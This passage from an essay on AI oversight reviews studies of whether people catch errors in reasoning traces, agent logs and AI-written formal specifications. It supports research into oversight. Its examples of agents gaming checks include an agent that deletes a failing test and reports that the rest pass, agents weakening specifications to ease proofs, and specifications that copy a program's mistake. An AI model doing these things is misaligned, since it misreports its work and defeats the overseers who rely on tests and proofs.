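| Raw trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

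Palod and colleagues found that people who saw a raw trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only two points more of the wrong ones. Overall, they judged as well as people who saw arguments for and against. These results are more favorable to raw traces than the paper's conclusion that they persuade people without informing them. But people who saw a raw trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so the traces gave them little help in catching errors.

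The summaries helped less than the raw traces, although Bhambri and colleagues had found that people considered summaries much easier to follow. Each percentage in the middle columns comes from only about 100 judgements, so chance could explain the four-point difference in correct judgements. The safer conclusion is that a summary can be much more pleasant to read without making people better at spotting a wrong answer.

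Brief reasoning can be about as persuasive as long reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), some participants had a relevant fact that they knew the AI lacked. These participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning.

An accurate summary can also omit a problem. Suppose an agent repairing the supplier's billing program writes that the test for disputed invoices still fails, deletes the test, and notes that the remaining tests pass. "Updated the tests and confirmed that they pass" would be an accurate summary, but a reader would have to check the original trace or the changes to the program to discover the deletion.

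Omissions are harder to notice than other errors, as Heninger observed of people reviewing the A-7 requirements. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read reasoning with different kinds of planted error. They failed to notice the error and still relied heavily on the answer in 27.5% of trials when the error was a missing step, compared with 14.5% when it was a contradiction. This may be partly because people fill in a missing step without realising it.

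Summaries can also remove signs of doubt. In a case from *When the Chain Breaks*, DeepSeek-R1 had to find a figure for a baseball player's 1977 season. It first gave some statistics with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", and later treated them as established facts without any new evidence. A summary that kept only the later statements would make a guess look like a fact, while someone reading the full trace could still find the earlier doubt.

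Having the full record doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewed work by AI agents, and six of them justified accepting a wrong result by saying the process had seemed reasonable.

### Long traces and agent logs

These experiments provide only indirect evidence about auditing very long traces. Most used school-level problems and a few steps of text, and many of the traces came from models such as DeepSeek-R1 that are now well behind the best. None of the experiments varied trace length and measured how many errors people missed.

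Researchers have built tools for checking longer traces, but they have mostly not tested whether the tools help people find more errors. The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* marks suspicious steps and shows which later steps depend on them. A mathematics student used it on a 97-step trace and found that the wrong answer came from a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the next digit without reducing it. Sixteen people tried the tool and rated it highly, but none did the same tasks with plain text. In a separate test, the tool caught about 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty, so a person still had to check each warning.

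Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' *REASONINGLENS* (2026) turns traces of up to tens of thousands of tokens into diagrams that readers can expand level by level. The researchers tested it by having AI models search for errors planted in 130 traces. The strongest model had an F1 of 0.82 overall but only 0.60 for logic errors. People checked that the planted errors made sense, but the test did not measure whether the diagrams helped people find them.

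The best evidence about people reading long texts comes from researchers who needed labelled examples of failure in agent logs, which record an agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators read each log of a failed task and picked the earliest step responsible for the failure. Kappa measures their agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

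| | Customer service logs | Programming logs |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 29 steps | 120 steps |
| Agreement between pairs of annotators | 91% | 67% |
| Kappa | 0.91 | 0.67 |

The reported figures for programming logs overstate agreement because Qi and colleagues excluded the 24 logs, out of 110, on which all three annotators had chosen different steps. With those logs included, pairs of annotators would have agreed only about 52% of the time. Length may not be the only reason for the low agreement, since code is also harder to read than a conversation about booking a flight.

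The annotators also had far more help than an ordinary auditor. They knew that the agent had failed, had suggestions from three AI models, and could see which tests had failed for the programming logs. The suggestions might have increased agreement among the annotators, although no model's suggestions matched the final choice in more than 56% of the programming logs.

Qi and colleagues describe how they trained and paid the annotators but not how long each log took to check. *SearchAuditor* (2026) gives some idea of the time needed. Its logs of failed web searches averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, or roughly 49,000 words. Reading a whole log at 300 words a minute would take about two and three-quarter hours, though a person could skim some of it. The researchers considered unaided reading "prohibitively slow" and had Claude Opus 4.6 mark the suspicious parts first. One person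 then checked each log, so there was no second opinion to compare.

Other projects divide the work in different ways, so their agreement figures are hard to compare. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 logs with more than 63,000 steps. An AI model drafted the labels and two people checked them, with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, but some of their agreement may have come from starting with the same draft. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators discussed the logs until they agreed, so their unanimous labels don't show how often they would have agreed independently.

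Some researchers now leave most or all of the reading to AI. In *ReCast* (2026), three AI models labelled 1,496 failed runs, and people reviewed only the 384 on which the models did not reach a consensus. A mistake shared by two models could therefore become a label without any person seeing it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Claude annotated all 96 logs.

Even when readers find an error, it may not be one that matters. Qi and colleagues had three people inspect every step of 50 logs of failed runs from other collections, and counted a step as wrong only if all three agreed. They still found an average of 7.6 wrong steps per log, of which only one was critical. The agent later repaired 62% of the others. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) likewise found that wrong steps in reasoning traces rarely affected the final answer.

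An auditor who spots a mistake on page 3 may have to read to the end to learn whether the agent corrected it. People find this hard to judge. Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed less on whether the agent had later repaired a mistake, left it in place or never relied on it (kappa 0.38) than on whether a step was wrong (kappa 0.54).

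## Tests of specifications written by AI models

People don't need to read an agent's log if a computer can check the finished work. An AI model can write a program, a formal specification of what the program should do, and a proof that the program meets the specification. A *proof checker*, usually built around a small core that experts have examined closely, then checks every step of the proof. If it accepts the proof, people can skip reading the program, the proof and the model's reasoning.

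A proof shows only that a program does what its specification requires, so people who used to check the program have to check the specification instead.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the supplier asks a model for a program that sorts unpaid invoices by how many days overdue they are. The model writes this specification:

```
for every two positions i < j in the output:
    output[i] ≤ output[j]
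```

It then writes a program that always returns an empty list, which loses all of the supplier's invoices. The proof checker still accepts the proof that the program sorts correctly, because an empty list has no two positions and so nothing in it can be out of order.

The specification doesn't require the output to contain the same invoices as the input. Adding that requirement is also easy to get wrong. In the table, the program has to sort three invoices that are 40, 10 and 40 days overdue, and each column adds a requirement to those in the columns before it.

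| Output | In order | Same length as input | Same values as input | Each value equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 40, 40 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| (empty) | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 10, 10, 10 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 10, 10, 40 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

The last output leaves out one of the 40-day invoices and lists the 10-day invoice twice. To exclude it, the specification must require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its specification for a similar problem, where a program must sort every third number in a list and leave the rest alone. Without the requirement, a program that turned 5, 8, 9, 2 into 0, 8, 9, 0 would meet the specification.

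### Testing a specification with examples

A computer can find some of these gaps by testing the specification on an example. This is easy in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker, because when a test calls a piece of code, the checker uses only that code's specification. Suppose a test requires a program to sort 40, 10, 40 into 10, 40, 40. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, the checker can't derive that result, so the test fails even if the program sorts correctly.

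In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written specifications for 110 small Dafny programs. They removed the specifications that experts had written and left the code, the English comments and the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 then wrote new specifications, with up to ten attempts and access to the checker's error messages. The researchers compared the new specifications with the experts' by hand and found that 106 of the 110 were logically equivalent.

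One of the four exceptions was too strict. The comment allowed any position where a value occurs in a list, but the model's specification required the first. The program happened to return the first, so it passed. The researchers caught this with a test that was supposed to fail, and the model corrected all four specifications after similar tests.

This result is impressive, but the models had a lot of help. The programs were correct and averaged about 23 lines, and people had already written good tests for them. Someone who asks a model for a new program may have only a paragraph of English, and may not think of the example that would expose a gap in the specification.

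### Comparing specifications by proof

Yang and colleagues gave six models less help. For each of 164 short programming problems, each model received an English description and a correct Python program, and had one attempt to write a specification for the proof checker Rocq. Experts had spent several person-weeks writing their own specifications for the same problems.

To grade a specification, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro try to prove that it accepted the correct outputs for hundreds of inputs. They also tested the specification on ten wrong outputs. Among the models, Gemini did best, but its specifications passed for only 46 problems. Even the experts' specifications passed for just 50, because Gemini often failed to find the proofs. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model's specifications were wrong.

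The researchers also compared the models' specifications directly with the experts'. Two specifications are equivalent if everything that satisfies either one also satisfies the other, so showing equivalence takes two proofs, one in each direction. For 29 problems, both a model and the experts had a specification that passed the earlier tests. Gemini found both proofs for nine of these pairs, one proof for three and neither for 17. The researchers read the three half-proved pairs and found that they were equivalent too. At least 12 of the 29 pairs were therefore equivalent, and it is unknown whether the other 17 were.

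In the test with wrong outputs, none of the specifications that accepted every correct output accepted a wrong one. But this test can also miss flaws, because the wrong outputs came from slightly altered programs, for example with a "less than" reversed. An altered sorting program might put the invoices in descending order, and the specification that requires only ascending order would rightly reject the result. The test would reveal that specification's flaw only if one of the ten wrong outputs happened to be in ascending order.

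### When the program is already wrong

Both of these studies gave the models correct programs. People usually verify a program because they don't know whether it is correct, and a model that reads a faulty program may copy the fault into the specification.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested specifications written by AI models for 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs, all written by people for programming contests. They gave the models the contest problem and the program, but didn't tell them whether the program was correct. A good specification should make a faulty program fail.

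Only about a quarter of the faulty programs got a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful to the problem. The true share may be higher, because they couldn't classify 42% of GPT-5.5's usable specifications. They also turned off the models' thinking mode, so the models may do better in normal use.

The figures for programs that passed matter more to someone deciding whether to trust a proof. The last column below is calculated from the study's results, assuming that half of all programs are faulty.

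| Model | Correct programs that passed | Faulty programs that passed | Faulty share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 39% |

With GPT-5.5, about one in eight programs with a machine-checked proof would give wrong answers, even though the proofs would be sound. In 60% of the cases where a faulty program passed, the specification repeated the program's mistake. In the rest, the specification was too weak to expose the mistake.

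Copying a program's formula into its specification can make the program easier to verify, as one of the contest problems shows. The problem defines a shape that starts as a single cell and grows at each step by every cell that shares a side with it. A correct program computed the number of cells with the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given both the problem and the program, it wrote a specification that followed the step-by-step definition, and the checker couldn't prove that the formula always matched that definition. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied the formula into the specification, and the checker accepted it immediately.

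That second proof shows only that the program computes the formula it contains, so the specification that was easiest to prove was the least useful as a check. If the programmer had typed a plus instead of the minus, a specification copied from the program would have had the same mistake, and the proof would still have succeeded.

Wang and colleagues also tried a less formal method called HoarePrompt, in which a model describes in English what is true at each point in a program and then judges whether the program solves the problem. On a smaller set of 557 programs, GPT-5.5 approved 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones. If half of all programs were faulty, about 7% of the programs it approved would be faulty, compared with 13% of the programs proved to meet their specifications. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but in this study there was more doubt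 about whether the specification was right.

### What readers thought and what they noticed

If tests and proofs can't establish that a specification is right, people have to read it. Researchers have mostly asked readers for their opinions of AI-written specifications.

*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes specifications for C programs. Seventeen students trained in the specification language rated 70 specifications from 1 to 5. For each of 14 functions, there was one specification written by people and four written by different AI systems, and the students didn't know which was which. The last column comes from a separate test on 50 programs and shows how many of the conditions in the human-written specifications each system reproduced when it used GPT-5.

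| Source | Helps me understand the program | Captures what the program should do | Human-written conditions reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.99 | 3.95 | – |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 | 76% |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 | 60% |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 | 31% |
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 | 16% |

The students clearly recognised the worst specifications. But their ratings for the top three sources did not differ significantly, although SpecGen had missed 40% of the human-written conditions in the other test. SpecGen's shortfall may have been smaller for the 14 functions the students saw, since Ma and colleagues chose functions for which every system had produced something. Even so, a good rating is poor evidence that a specification is complete.

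In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) had Claude and Llama models turn 30 provisions of Canadian food-safety law into Gherkin's "Given", "When" and "Then" scenarios. Ten software students each assessed 12 of the 60 results, so two people read each one.

In all 120 assessments, the students gave one of the top two grades for clarity. They also rated 94% of the specifications mostly or fully complete. Yet 64 of their 105 written comments raised possible problems, and 25 comments pointed to missing requirements, steps or types of product.

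One provision concerns packaged food made abroad. If the label names a Canadian business, the words "Imported by" or "Imported for" must come before the name, in English and French, unless the label shows where the food came from. The AI-written Gherkin was easy to understand and required the label to show the business's name and location, but it left out the words "Imported by" and "Imported for", which were the main point of the rule. Both students who read it noticed that something was missing.

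The students' success is encouraging, but they had a short provision to compare with the specification. Nobody had listed all the errors, so the study can't show how many the students missed. They judged three specifications unrealistic, but both readers agreed about only one of them, which hints that single readers miss some errors.

Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most serious risk, because readers expect AI models to invent things and are more likely to notice when they do. The students also had to check specifications that were about twice as long as the legal provisions themselves.

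Neither study planted errors to see whether readers would find them. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, had drafted, but not yet run, an experiment with a planted error. It would mainly compare two formal notations. Software engineers who know neither notation, along with AI models, would answer questions about five specifications. Some questions would have no answer in the text, and one specification would contain a deliberate error, to catch readers who answer from memory. This would test understanding much better than ratings do, but it wouldn't show how understanding changes as specifications grow, because all five are short.

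### Short statements and long proofs

Readers are most likely to find an error when they have very little to read, so the best arrangement is a short statement that people read and a long proof that only a computer checks.

Hickey's main example is a program that receives messages and forwards them if the sender has permission to post on their topic. Hickey imagines a specification of 15 lines, a program of 350 lines and a proof of 1,200 lines. With simpler names, one part of the specification looks like this in Lean, a widely used proof checker:

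```
theorem only_permitted (m : Message) (s : Sender) :
    Forwarded (route s m) → MayPost s (topic m)
```

In English, the theorem is that if the program forwards message *m* from sender *s*, then *s* may post on the topic of *m*. The reader can ignore how `route` works, because the proof covers that, but has to read the definitions of `Message`, `Forwarded`, `MayPost` and `topic`. In Hickey's format, the sender's number starts at byte 4 of a message and the topic number at byte 8. If the definition of `topic` used byte 4 by mistake, the theorem would look the same but would use the sender's number as the topic number. A reader who skips the definitions is trusting their names, as a COBOL reader trusts a paragraph name, although here the definitions take up only a few lines.

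The theorem also has a gap like the one in the sorting example. A program that blocks every message satisfies it, because it never forwards anything without permission. Hickey's other two specifications don't exclude such a program. One requires the program to correctly read any message it has encoded, and the other limits how often senders can post and how much time and memory the program uses.

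Hickey proposes automatic checks that would catch some of these gaps. One requires a proof that the program forwards at least one message. This rules out a program that blocks everything, but not one that forwards a single message and blocks the rest. Another tries five concrete examples. A third inserts ten bugs into the program and checks that the proof fails each time. If one of those bugs made the program drop permitted messages, the proof would still succeed, which would expose the gap, but the ten bugs might not include one of that kind.

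Real verified code can have the same kind of gap. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, show a function that adds a value to the end of a list. Its contract has two lines, roughly:

```
requires  head is a well-formed list
ensures   result is a well-formed list
```

The checker needs another 34 lines of notes to verify a 16-line function, and a reader can safely skip nearly all of them. The contract is useful for showing that the function handles memory safely, but a function that returned the list unchanged would also satisfy it. Somebody who saw the function's name next to the word "verified" could easily think that the contract also guaranteed the new value was in the list.

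Sorting has a short specification, because "the same items in order" fully describes the result, but some tasks don't. A complete specification of the supplier's 20 clauses would need to cover payments, disputes, returns and waivers, and would probably be about as long as the clauses themselves. If the billing program were proved to meet this specification, people wouldn't have to read the program, but they would still have to work out how the clauses affect each other.

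The supplier could instead choose the few properties that matter most, such as "no invoice ever carries two late fees" and "no payment goes to a disputed invoice". The second would have exposed the July problem. Each fits on one line and takes a minute to consider. They would leave most of the program's behaviour unspecified, so the supplier would still need other ways to check it.

### Writing the specification first

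Hickey wants to organise all new software development around specifications. People would write or approve a specification, AI agents would produce the program and proof, and nobody would review the code. Hickey argues that agents can now write code faster than people can read it, and that checking 5,000 lines of code for subtle faults is slow and exhausting.

This order of work avoids one of the problems that Wang and colleagues found, because a model can't copy a mistake from a program that doesn't exist yet. They tried something similar by having models work out the expected behaviour from the contest problem before looking at the program. On faulty programs, this alone raised the number of good specifications only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts. Adding several rounds of revision raised it to 799. But GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revision, perhaps because it adjusted good specifications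 to fit faulty programs.

Hickey estimated that reading only specifications would reduce review work by more than 90%, but had not yet measured this. In a test on five software components, asking an agent to specify and verify its code cost up to 2.9 times as much as having it write the code alone, though less than 1.4 times as much for three components. A public Lean project already uses some of the automatic checks daily, but most of the rest of the system is still a proposal.

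An agent that struggles with a proof could make its task easier by weakening the specification. Hickey treats this as a serious risk and would lock the specification while the agent writes the program. Two papers give some reason to worry. Fan and colleagues asked models to add the contracts that a checker needs to verify 303 C functions, and about 8% of those contracts no longer matched the intended behaviour. Faria and colleagues had to tell their models not to insert unproved assumptions or delete tests.

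Locking the file protects a specification only after somebody has approved it. In Hickey's plan, each engineer has an AI assistant that helps write the specification and then explains it in plain English. If the specification lacks a requirement, the explanation may omit it too, and an engineer who reads only the explanation could miss the problem. A second AI agent would write test examples from the original request, which could catch some omissions. But if the request was ambiguous, both agents might misread it in the same way.

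People may also approve specifications because the tool makes it easy. Faria and colleagues had seven master's students write specifications for small programs, with and without an AI assistant. The checker and the tests accepted the students' results in 86% of tasks with the assistant and 42% without it, and the students took about six minutes with it instead of 11. The researchers didn't test whether the students would have noticed a specification that passed but was wrong.
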